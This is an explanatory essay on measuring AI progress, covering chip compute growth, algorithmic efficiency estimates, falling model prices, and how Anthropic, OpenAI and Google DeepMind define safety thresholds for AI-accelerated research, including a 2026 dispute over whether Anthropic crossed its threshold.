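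*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, October 2026) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold, as Nvidia began to sell the H100 in volume after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant. Chip sales partly move in steps, as the model frontier does, so the apparent slowdown may also be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips.

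Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that AI computing power was growing 3.3x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. The data started in 2022, so they included the surge of 2023. Epoch AI described this as growth in total available capacity, which is a stock, but fitted the trend to quarterly sales, which are a flow. Capacity and sales grow at nearly the same rate when sales have grown steadily for years, but at different rates after sales growth speeds up or slows down.

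### Slower growth with larger additions

In an invented example with the same growth rates as the October finding, a country starts with no AI chips and buys 1 unit of computing power in the first year, 6 in the second, 15 in the third and 37.5 in the fourth.

| Year | Bought that year | Growth in purchases | Increase in purchases | Total owned | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | 1 | |
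| 2 | 6 | 6x | 5 | 7 | 7x |
| 3 | 15 | 2.5x | 9 | 22 | 3.1x |
| 4 | 37.5 | 2.5x | 22.5 | 59.5 | 2.7x |

Growth in purchases fell from 6x to 2.5x a year, while the yearly increase rose from 5 to 9 to 22.5 units. "Growth has slowed sharply" and "the country is adding more computing power than ever" are therefore both true. The growth factor is the right figure for extrapolating the trend. The increase matters more to chip factories and power companies, which have to supply 22.5 more units than the year before.

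The total grew faster than purchases in the third and fourth years. Each year's growth in the total is

1 + (purchases this year) / (total at the end of last year)

After a surge, the total keeps growing quickly for a while because purchases are large compared with the total before the surge. If purchases keep growing 2.5x a year, the total's growth rate also approaches 2.5x a year.

Epoch AI's sales data show the same pattern. The table gives the total computing power that Nvidia and Google sold, or in Google's case obtained for itself, in the first quarter of each year.

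| First quarter | Millions of H100 equivalents | Growth on a year earlier | Increase on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.12 | | |
| 2024 | 0.69 | 5.9x | 0.58 |
| 2025 | 2.14 | 3.1x | 1.45 |

The growth factor nearly halved, and the increase was 2.5 times as large.

Epoch AI reports that the whole industry's stock of computing power tripled in 2025, while newly installed compute grew 2.7x, so two thirds of the computing power in place at the end of the year was less than a year old. With growth this fast, wear and tear hardly affects the estimates, and Epoch AI ignores it. Chips more than five years old would make up only 0.4% of a stock that tripled every year, but 40% of one that grew 20% a year. In the slower case, an estimate that ignored retired chips would be far too high.

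Global AI computing power totaled more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By the third quarter, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, was alone shipping 2 million H100 equivalents in a quarter, according to Somala and You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (2026).

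### Chips, megawatts or work done

Broadcom's quarterly growth also depends on the unit. It shipped about 65% more chips than in the previous quarter but twice as much computing power, because the newer chips were faster. Annualized, that is 7.4x in chips and 16x in computing power, though these rates are extrapolated from a single quarter. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centers in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about 4x a year because newer chips do more work per watt.

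Growth estimates differ most between measures of useful work and measures of operations. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) reports that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6x in a year. Over the same year, the number of operations the installed chips could perform grew 2.6x.

Both figures describe a stock, so they differ only in the unit. To write each word, a model must read its parameters from memory, and a large model is spread over many chips that pass results to one another. A fast chip may therefore spend much of its time waiting for data. Li's new measure, introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. Newer chips improved more in memory and communication than in raw speed, so each unit of raw computing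 power in the stock could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. This part of the growth depends on replacing older designs, and Epoch AI expects it to slow.

The main growth rates describe different things, so one can't stand in for another.

| Growth | What it measures | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | Operations in the training of frontier language models | How much more compute goes into one model? |
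| 3.3x a year | Capacity of the largest data center | How large a training run could one site handle? |
| 2.5x a year | Operations per second of the chips sold each quarter | How fast is the supply of new computing power rising? |
| 2.6x in a year | Operations per second of all installed chips | How much more computing power is there in total? |
| 4.6x in a year | Agent work that all installed chips could do | How many more AI agents could run at once? |

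None of these rates includes gains in algorithmic efficiency.

### How number precision inflates chip gains

A chip's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it handles, meaning how many bits each one takes up. A 16-bit number carries more detail than an 8-bit one, but a typical AI chip can process about twice as many 8-bit numbers a second. Comparing an old chip at 16 bits with a new one at 8 bits therefore makes the gain look about twice as large.

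One example is the comparison between Nvidia's A100, from 2020, and its B200, which first appears in Epoch AI's sales data at the end of 2024. Epoch AI rates every chip at 8 bits, and counts an A100 as 0.32 of an H100 and a B200 as 2.5 H100s. The other rows below assume that halving the number of bits doubles the speed.

| Comparison | Gain | Growth a year over 4.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| A100 at 8 bits, B200 at 8 bits | 8x | 1.6x |
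| A100 at 16 bits, B200 at 8 bits | 16x | 1.9x |
| A100 at 16 bits, B200 at 4 bits | 32x | 2.2x |

The like-for-like rate of 1.6x a year matches the improvement per chip in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which compares all chips at 16-bit precision. Using the same precision at the start and end of the comparison matters more than the level of precision.

The mixed comparison isn't always misleading. A company that trained models at 16 bits on A100s and now trains at 8 bits on B200s gets about 16 times as many operations from each chip. If the less precise numbers train the model about as well, the whole gain is useful. Epoch AI uses 8 bits as its standard because it understands that major AI companies now train models that way. But a factor of two in the gain comes from the switch to 8 bits, and companies are slow to make such switches. According to Epoch AI, new number formats have taken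 three to four years to spread widely. This kind of gain also can't repeat for long, because 8 bits can be halved only three times before reaching 1.

Precision affects estimates of training compute too. OpenAI counted every addition or multiplication as one operation, whatever its precision. Suppose that between 2020 and 2025 companies switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, doubling the operations they got from the same chips. Growth of 5x a year over those five years is 3,125x in total. Without the switch, growth would have been half that, 1,563x, or 4.4x a year, so the switch would account for a modest part of the 5x trend. Some laws set their thresholds in operations, so a company that switched to 8 bits could reach a threshold sooner on the same chips.

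## How fast are AI algorithms and prices improving?

Researchers keep finding ways to get more from each operation, which growth in computing power doesn't capture. Analysts usually measure this gain in algorithmic efficiency by tracking the least compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

Measuring algorithmic progress requires choosing a performance level, an older method as the baseline, and a model size for the comparison. Most central estimates for training fall between 1.7x and 10x a year.

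### Matching AlexNet with less compute

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) compares how many operations it takes to train different networks to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the photographs in a standard test. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each had used when it reached that accuracy. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 1/44 as many operations as AlexNet. Efficiency therefore grew 1.7x a year, doubling every 16 months. Moore's Law would give an 11x improvement over the same seven years.

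The 44x figure depends partly on how long AlexNet's creators trained it. They passed over the training images 90 times, but the network was within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62 passes. If they had stopped there, the gain would have been 30x.

The learning rate schedule mattered more. The learning rate controls how much a network changes at each training step, and the standard training recipe lowers it in sudden cuts. Many of the newer networks passed AlexNet's accuracy immediately after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule for every network except AlexNet, which often raised the measured efficiency by 2–4x and barely changed the final accuracy. A factor of four equals the gap between the measured 44x efficiency gain and the gain Moore's Law would have given over the same period.

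A measure that starts at AlexNet also omits the advance AlexNet itself made, since earlier methods would have needed far more compute to match it. Hernandez and Brown argue that such first-time breakthroughs may represent efficiency gains of 100x or more, and that 44x is therefore probably too low.

A higher target made little difference in image recognition, where the doubling time was 17 months at the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger network. Efficiency rose much faster in other tasks, including a 61x gain in machine translation over three years. OpenAI retrained its system for the video game Dota 2 with a fifth of the compute after two months. Annualized, the Dota gain is more than 15,000x, but one team's progress over two months is weak evidence of a yearly rate.

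### Estimating the gain for language models

Language models rarely offer such a clean comparison, because few old and new models perform equally well. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, instead fitted a formula to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. It predicts a model's loss, or error in predicting text:

loss = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

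Here N is the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), D is the amount of training text and t is the year. The other letters are constants that a computer estimates. The terms in e make a newer model behave as though it had more parameters and training text than it does. This extra amount is the algorithmic progress.

The estimate is that efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, or improves 2.7x a year. The 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which is 6.3x to 1.8x a year. Pooling the ten formulas that predicted best gives a similar median but a much wider interval, from 1.5 months (256x a year) to 17.6 months.

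People often quote the paper's larger number, a 22,000-fold gain. It comes from extrapolating a trend of about 3x a year over 2014 to 2023. No comparison in the data shows a gain of even 10,000x, and the paper warns against reading too much into the extrapolation. Later authors have dated the 22,000x to 2012–2023, which would lower the yearly rate to 2.5x.

The share of progress credited to algorithms also depends on the method. Over the same nine years, training compute grew about a millionfold, which together with algorithmic gains increased effective compute about 22 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 42% of that growth. A second method in the same paper, which credits each factor with its average contribution to lowering loss, attributes only 5–40% of the improvement to algorithms.

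### What compute does not explain

Ho and colleagues returned to the question in the Rosetta Stone paper of 2025, using their capability scale in place of the loss. They related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within the same family, which share algorithms and data. Three families had enough data, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, and their k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting one year's rise from compute alone would take e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, times as much compute.

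This estimate treats algorithmic progress as a residual, the part of AI progress that compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that growth in labor and capital doesn't explain. Any error in estimating the effect of compute therefore becomes an error in the estimated effect of algorithms.

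That error can be large here because k appears in an exponent. The LLaMA 2 models give a k of 0.20 and an efficiency gain of 4x a year, while the LLaMA 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20x. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the 20x estimate but found no strong reason to drop it.

| Method in the Rosetta Stone paper | Efficiency gain a year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from three families, following the most capable models | 6x | 1x to 50x |
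| k from three families, following the models with the highest b | 9x | 3x to 40x |
| k from all models together, following the most capable models | 2.7x | 1.1x to 6.5x |
| k from all models together, following the models with the highest b | 3.5x | 2.6x to 4.8x |
| No formula, comparing models of similar capability | 10x | 2x to 400x |

Fitting all models together uses much more data, but newer models have both more compute and better algorithms. The fit attributes some of the algorithmic gains to compute, so these estimates of algorithmic progress are probably too low.

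The method in the last row is the closest to what Hernandez and Brown did, and its estimates can vary greatly with the target level. The compute needed fell 300x a year for models that score 1.3 to 1.6 on the capability scale, but only 2x a year for models that score 2.0 to 2.3. Each figure is based on a dozen models or fewer, so much of the spread is probably noise, and the paper calls this method unreliable.

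Epoch AI's overview of its index gives a central estimate that the training compute needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of about six each year. The estimate is rough, with a range of 1x to 50x that includes the earlier figure of 2.7x.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these formulas assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested that assumption by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade.

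Most of the innovations gave gains of less than 2x each, and the gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains would give a total of 21.7x, but the innovations together gave 7.9x, far less than 22,000x.

The missing gains seem to come from innovations that help large models more than small ones. The main one is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In the experiments, a transformer needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and 1/29 to reach a harder one. Extending those trends gives a 77x compute advantage at the scale of 2017 models. The other innovation is a better balance between parameters and training text, known as Chinchilla scaling.

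| Training compute, in operations | Efficiency gain over the LSTM | Yearly rate if spread over 2012–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ (measured) | 7.9x | 1.2x |
| 10¹⁶ (estimated) | 20x | 1.3x |
| 1.3 × 10²² (extrapolated) | 3,360x | 2.1x |

Algorithms improved more slowly than computer chips at the smallest scale and much faster at the largest. For chips, Gundlach and colleagues use a figure of 32x in ten years. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of the algorithmic gain at the largest scale, measured in logarithms.

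Whether efficiency appears to grow can depend on the baseline. Some recent transformers have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the model for each word. Gundlach and colleagues treat such a model as twice as efficient as a plain transformer at every scale. Suppose a company trains one each year, with more compute each time and no new ideas. Each model is twice as efficient as a plain transformer, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero. If the baseline is instead an LSTM, which falls further behind as scale increases, efficiency rises 63% a year.

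A forecaster who extends a trend measured against an old baseline may be predicting gains that current models already have. If companies stopped increasing compute, much of the measured algorithmic progress would stop too.

There is good evidence for the direction of this effect but weak evidence for its size. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 3,360x estimate extrapolates the trends across about six orders of magnitude. LSTMs have also had much less tuning at large scale than transformers, and more tuning could narrow the gap between them. Even at 3,360x, the estimate is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000x figure, and better training data might explain the difference.

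*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version of the idea, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic quality and T is training compute. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising A further has no effect until T also grows. The paper also offers another interpretation of the experiments, which is that researchers may have found algorithms that work well at large scale because companies were scaling up. If compute had stayed flat, they might have looked for and found methods that help small models.

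Gundlach and colleagues leave the gain from reasoning models out of their estimates. Citing other work, they put that gain at the equivalent of 10x more compute in the first stage of training. Reasoning models achieve it by doing more work for each answer, so the saving in training comes with a higher cost of use.

### The falling price of a fixed score

Prices allow the same kind of measurement in dollars instead of operations, but they fall for reasons besides better algorithms. In a contest that Hernandez and Brown describe, the cost of training a network to ResNet-50's accuracy fell 184x in less than a year, from $2,323 to $12.60. The operations needed for the same accuracy had fallen only 10x in four years. Cheaper cloud computing, faster chips and better use of those chips also cut the cost.

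Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of using AI to reach given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In the full report for Epoch AI, *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates that this price has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of about 13 a year.

The most striking case is on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The unrounded prices differ by a factor of 725, which works out to a fall of 81x a year if the gap is counted as 18 months and 104x a year if it is counted as 17.

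Both the 13x and the 81x can be true because prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new.

| Age of the performance level | Price fall a quarter | Price fall a year |
|---|---|---|
| New | 66% | 75x |
| Average over all ages | 47% | 13x |
| Two years | 32% | 4.7x |

Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors arrive. They describe the later price decline as half as fast as the earlier one, which is correct for the quarterly percentages. In log growth rates, the later decline is about a third as fast, and the factor by which prices fall each year is a sixteenth as large.

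The slowdown explains only part of the GPQA case. If the log rate of price decline slows steadily over the two years, a newly reached level of performance should become about 136 times cheaper in 18 months, or 26x a year. The price for GPQA fell about five times further than that. The example is real, but the decline was faster than usual, and it ends with the release of an unusually cheap model. Across the benchmarks, the yearly rate ranges from 7x for some games to 19x for some mathematics.

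Roodman and Bye also say that AI has become cheaper 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity did in the century to 1973. If these ratios compare log growth rates, electricity became about 5% cheaper a year and batteries about 13%. The ratios can't compare yearly factors, because dividing AI's 13x by 54 gives 0.24x, which would mean that the price of electricity roughly quadrupled each year.

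*The Price of Progress* (2025), which uses a large set of benchmark costs, finds that prices fall 5x to 10x a year. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a consultancy's blog post from August 2026, puts the latest year's fall at about 30x, using a different measure of cost per task. An earlier study by Epoch AI found falls of 9x to 900x a year, with 40x for GPT-4's level on PhD-level science questions. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were also the most recent, so they might not last. A 30x fall over just six months is enough to give a rate of 900x a year.

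### Eighteen months or twenty-three

*The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), contains one of the most quoted price claims. It reports that the cost of using a model that matches GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell from $20.00 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 by October 2024, "a more than 280-fold reduction in approximately 18 months." The full chapter, in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), has the same dates and wording.

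The fall is right, since 20 divided by 0.07 is 286. The window is wrong. November 2022 to October 2024 is 23 months.

| Window | Calculation | Yearly rate | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months, as stated | 280^(12/18) | 43x | 2.2 months |
| 23 months, from the dates | 280^(12/23) | 19x | 2.8 months |

Mistakenly shortening the 23-month period by five months more than doubles the calculated yearly rate of price decline. Rounding the final price matters far less. Over the full 23 months, any final price between 6.5 and 7.5 cents gives a rate between 18x and 20x per year.

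The corrected 19x is closer to Roodman and Bye's 13x, but the AI Index compares prices per token, while Roodman and Bye compare the cost of answering a question. The two measures can differ for models that reason at length, because a model that costs a tenth as much per token but writes ten times as many tokens costs the user the same per question.

### How economists adjust prices for quality

Statistical offices have long had to measure the prices of products that improve. The simplest method, a matched-model index, compares the price of the same product in two periods. It works badly for AI, where most price cuts come with a new model. If a company leaves its old model at the old price and releases an equally good one at a tenth of the price, the matched-model index shows no change.

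For computers and other goods that improve quickly, statisticians often use a hedonic index. They collect the prices and features of many products and estimate how much buyers pay for each feature. What remains is the change in price for constant quality. With one measure of quality, the formula is

ln(price) = a + b × quality + d × (1 in the later year, 0 in the earlier one)

The coefficient b measures how much price rises with quality, and e^d is the later year's price as a fraction of the earlier year's for the same quality. An interval scale such as the ECI works here because shifting its zero point changes only a.

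The table shows an invented market for AI work. In the first year, customers can buy only a model that scores 140. In the second, they do half their tasks with an equally good but cheaper model and half with a better one.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a task at a score of 140 | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Price of a task at a score of 150 | Not on sale | $4.00 |
| Average price customers pay for a task | $1.00 | $2.05 |

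A fixed-target measure and the hedonic index both show a tenfold fall in price. In the second year, ten extra points multiply the price by 40, so the index's quality coefficient, b, is 0.37. Its time coefficient, d, is −2.30, which means the price at constant quality fell to e^−2.30, or 0.10, of its earlier level. But customers pay about twice as much per task as before, even though they get more for their money, and no single number describes all of these changes.

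The hedonic index also implies that a task at a score of 150 would have cost $40 in the first year. Nobody could buy such a task that year, so the $40 is a guess based on the second year's prices. Economists call this the new-goods problem, and it is severe for AI because many customers most want the newest models. In the example, the better model receives 98% of the second year's spending.

Average prices also depend on how products are weighted. A consumer price index weights each product by how much people spend on it, while a simple average over benchmark scores counts performance levels that few people still buy as much as levels in high demand. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) makes the related point that Epoch AI's report doesn't measure the average price of AI.

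### Why the best models cost more

*The Price of Progress* found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5x to 10x a year, while the price of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3x to 18x a year because the models were bigger and did more reasoning. A buyer with a fixed task will therefore see prices fall, while one who always wants the best model will see them rise.

The same paper tried to estimate how much of the price fall comes from better algorithms. It looked only at open models, which anyone can host, because competition among hosts leaves less room for changes in profit margins. After dividing out the falling price of hardware, it found algorithmic gains of about 3x a year. Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper gives a similar figure of 2.7x, but for the cost of training a model rather than running one, so neither figure confirms the other.

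Profit margins are harder to rule out for closed models. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils H. Lehr objected that AI companies have been selling at a loss, so investor subsidies may explain part of the price fall. A constant subsidy would not change the trend, but a growing one would. If companies charged their full costs three years ago and only half of them now, the true fall would be about 10x a year instead of 13x. For the true fall to be only 5x a year, they would now have to charge less than 6% of their costs.

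Another commenter, Mira, pointed out that the cost of finished work includes failed attempts and a person to check the result, as well as the price of the AI's answer. Suppose a task costs $10 for AI and $10 for human checking. A 13-fold fall in the AI price cuts the total from $20 to $10.77, and a second 13-fold fall cuts it to $10.06.

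## What happens when a safety threshold is defined against a past rate of progress?

Some AI companies have promised extra safety measures once AI progress reaches a certain multiple of its past pace, so their choice of baseline affects when those measures start. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. One of its thresholds covers AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic is concerned that capabilities could then improve so fast that other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, would also develop quickly.

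### Three versions of one threshold

Version 2 of the policy, from October 2024, measured progress in effective compute. Progress would cross the threshold if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic put that average at roughly 35x a year, which made the threshold 35², or about 1,000x.

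Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) kept 2018–2024 as the baseline period but dropped the unit for measuring progress. The new test was whether a model could compress "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one. Readers could take that to mean doubling the pace of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant the pace of progress in aggregate AI capabilities.

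Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, has no fixed period. Progress crosses the threshold under two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect, and also at double the fastest extended rate it has observed, without significant AI contributions to research. "Extended" means over at least three model generations.
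- It is plausible that the doubling is substantially attributable to automated research, so that the trend would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost, would also cross it.

Each baseline covers a weakness in the other. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3x a year, and Anthropic then buys enough chips to raise compute growth to 9x, effective compute grows 27x a year instead of 9x. The expected rate rises to match, so faster spending alone can't cross the threshold. If research instead gets harder and the expected rate drops to 4x, a threshold based only on expectations would fall to 16x, but the fastest observed rate, 9x, keeps it at 81x.

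Using the fastest past rate also tends to set the threshold too high, because the fastest of several noisy estimates is usually an overestimate. Suppose the true pace was always 15 points a year on a capability index, and Anthropic measured it over four separate stretches with a standard error of 2.9 points each. The fastest of the four would average about 18, which raises the threshold from 30 points a year to 36. Requiring three model generations reduces this error by making each stretch longer.

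### Why doubling the pace turns 9x into 81x

In a footnote, Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years of baseline progress in one year. In its example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3x in a year, for a 9x effective scaleup. Twice that rate is a scaleup of 9 × 9, or 81x, in one year. Doubling the logarithmic growth rate, here from 2.20 to 4.39 in natural logarithms, squares the yearly growth factor.

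A reader who doubled the factor itself would set the threshold at 18x. That is only 1.3 times the baseline pace, because effective compute would grow 18x in about 16 months at the baseline rate.

Squaring also magnifies any error in the baseline. If the 2018–2024 average was 25x a year, the bar in version 2 should have been 625x, and if it was 50x, the bar should have been 2,500x. A year in which effective compute grew 100x would have been 2.1 times as fast as a 9x baseline but only 1.3 times as fast as a 35x one. Anthropic's policy gives 9x only as an example, not as an estimate of the real baseline.

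The table shows how much the bar depends on the baseline in three different measures.

| Measure | Baseline | Yearly pace | Bar at double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | Version 2's average, 2018 to 2024 | 35x | About 1,200x |
| Effective compute | Version 3.4's example | 9x | 81x |
| METR's time horizon | Models from 2019 to 2025 | 3.4x | 11.5x |
| METR's time horizon | Models since 2024 | 17x | 295x |
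| Epoch AI's index (ECI) | Before April 2024 | 8 points | 16 points |
| Epoch AI's index (ECI) | Since April 2024 | 15 points | 30 points |

The latest reported doubling time for the time horizon is 3.6 months, which is 1.9 times as fast as the 2019–2025 trend but slower than the trend since 2024. Progress is therefore either close to the threshold or far from it, depending on the baseline.

Even with the same baseline period, how close progress is to the threshold depends on the measure. On the ECI, progress since April 2024 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, so it had nearly met version 3.0's threshold before AI could have helped researchers much. But if training compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 6x, effective compute grows 30x, slightly slower than the 35x average Anthropic gave for 2018–2024. Efficiency estimates are rough, so this comparison could easily be wrong, but a threshold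 worded as "AI progress" could refer to either measure.

### Faster researchers and faster progress

The April clarification matters because a large rise in productivity produces a much smaller rise in the pace of progress. METR (2026), in a July note on researcher productivity, uses the formula

U = M^β

where M is how many times more code researchers produce, β is the share of their time they spent coding, and U is the resulting rise in their output. It assumes that AI doesn't help with the rest of their work. With eight times as much code and half of the time spent coding, output rises by √8, or 2.8x. The gain would be smaller if code is of little use without a matching increase in other work.

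Under the assumptions Cotra used for Anthropic, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor, which makes it 1.7x as fast. Algorithms supply only half of the growth in effective compute, so overall progress speeds up by about 1.3x. A company in this position would have passed a threshold of doubled productivity but would still be far from a threshold of doubled progress.

### Did Anthropic cross the threshold in 2026?

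In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR criticized for its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

The positions then moved quickly.

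| Date | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Anthropic's Risk Report | AI speeds up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| November 2 | Anthropic's amended prospectus | The company may imminently meet the threshold |
| November 5 | METR | The models of July 15 had plausibly crossed it |
| November 6 | Ajeya Cotra | Anthropic has already crossed it |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet it, though the assessment is uncertain |
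| November 10 | Anthropic's second amendment | The company has met it, based on expected models and its overall rate of progress |

The version of the August report that METR read was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it put the central estimate of the speedup just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but still found a true value above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

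METR has the stronger argument here. An estimate of 1.97 is below 2, but the gap is tiny compared with the uncertainty, so a yes-or-no answer hides how close the call is. METR's later estimate from Anthropic's index was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If we loosely treat that interval as a probability range for the true ratio, there is around a 40% chance that the ratio is above 2.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's explanation of why it set the threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic most fears a runaway in which effective compute grows by 10³ to 10¹⁰ times within a year, and it treats a doubling as a "potential early warning" of that. The 1,000x threshold in version 2 was already at the bottom of this range, so it would have given a late warning.

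METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but they disagreed about whether the warning threshold had been reached.

### Which disagreements are about the baseline

Sources differ on which earlier period to use. Mowshowitz gives METR's baseline as March 2024 to October 2025, while Cotra describes it as the previous twelve months. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) compares the pace with "a year earlier". The twelve months before October 2025 include Claude 3.7, 4 and 4.5, which is just enough for three generations, but only if each version number counts as one. The policy's footnote doesn't define a generation.

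Version 3.4's baseline is the fastest extended rate, not the average, so none of these matches it exactly. Anthropic's index rose about 15 points a year during METR's baseline period and about 29 afterward. If the fastest qualifying stretch was 17 points a year, the later rate would be about 1.7 times the baseline. The earlier trend was nearly straight, so the fastest stretch was probably close to the average.

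The baseline could also be too high, because it should exclude significant AI contributions and Anthropic's researchers were already using AI in 2025. If AI had raised the baseline pace by 10%, the pace without it would have been 13.6 points a year, and the ratio would be 2.1.

The result also depends on whose models are counted. Version 2 tracked the world's most capable model, while METR's ratio of 1.9 is for Anthropic's models. METR's ratio for all developers was 1.4, well short of doubling.

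### Which disagreements are about cause

Mowshowitz notes that in the August Risk Report, Anthropic still held that AI had not caused the jump at Mythos. If so, part of the measured speed-up should not count in a test of automated research. METR, by contrast, guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

How much this matters depends on whether AI has to account for the whole doubling. If AI's share was 80%, AI alone would not have doubled the pace, so on a strict reading the threshold was not crossed. But Anthropic requires only that the doubling be plausibly "substantially attributable" to automation. METR's estimate easily meets that standard, even if the true share is only half. Uncertainty about the cause was a reasonable ground for doubt in August, but by November the result depended mainly on the size of the speed-up.

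The last two entries in the timeline differ in whether they judge existing models or expected ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the system card is about a single model while the November 10 filing is about where Anthropic expects its research to go, so both can be true. Version 3.4 allows either basis, since it covers a doubling that Anthropic observes or expects. The recent pace is 29 points a year and the threshold is about 30, so even a small expected increase is enough to reach it.

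Including expectations makes sense for a warning, because measurement is slow. Suppose the old trend of 15 points a year is known exactly and a new model's score has a standard error of 2 points. Progress at 2x and progress at 1.5x differ by 7.5 points a year, so it takes more than six months for the gap to reach two standard errors. In that time, a company progressing at 2x makes a year's worth of progress at the old pace. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation, and here Anthropic had also redacted much of the evidence.

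Cotra's reading seems right on the wording, because the standard for cause is low and the estimate is close to two. Anthropic reached the same conclusion four days later, on narrower grounds.

Crossing the threshold calls for stronger security and monitoring, and for outside review of any Risk Report with significant redactions, but it doesn't require Anthropic to stop development. Anthropic also promises to delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its models. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), the November 2 filing also stated that Anthropic has no plans to let Claude build its successors without substantial human oversight.

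### The baselines of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses 2024 as its reference year. A model reaches the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement if it raises the productivity of OpenAI's researchers, relative to 2024, as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would. One way to reach the "Critical" threshold is to make a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

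OpenAI gives four weeks as its example of a fifth of the original time, which implies that the original step took about 20 weeks. That fits the time from o1's full release in December 2024 to o3's release in April 2025. Counting from o1-preview's release in September 2024 instead gives 31 weeks, so the threshold would be about six weeks.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes a level for AI that has led to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The definition doesn't specify which past period to compare against or how large the speedup must be. A second level covers models that can fully automate the work of any team at Google working to improve AI, at a comparable cost.

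| Framework | Reference period | Speed-up required | Yearly bar if the baseline is 9x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Fastest extended stretch without significant AI help | 2x | 81x |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | 2024 | 5x | About 59,000x |
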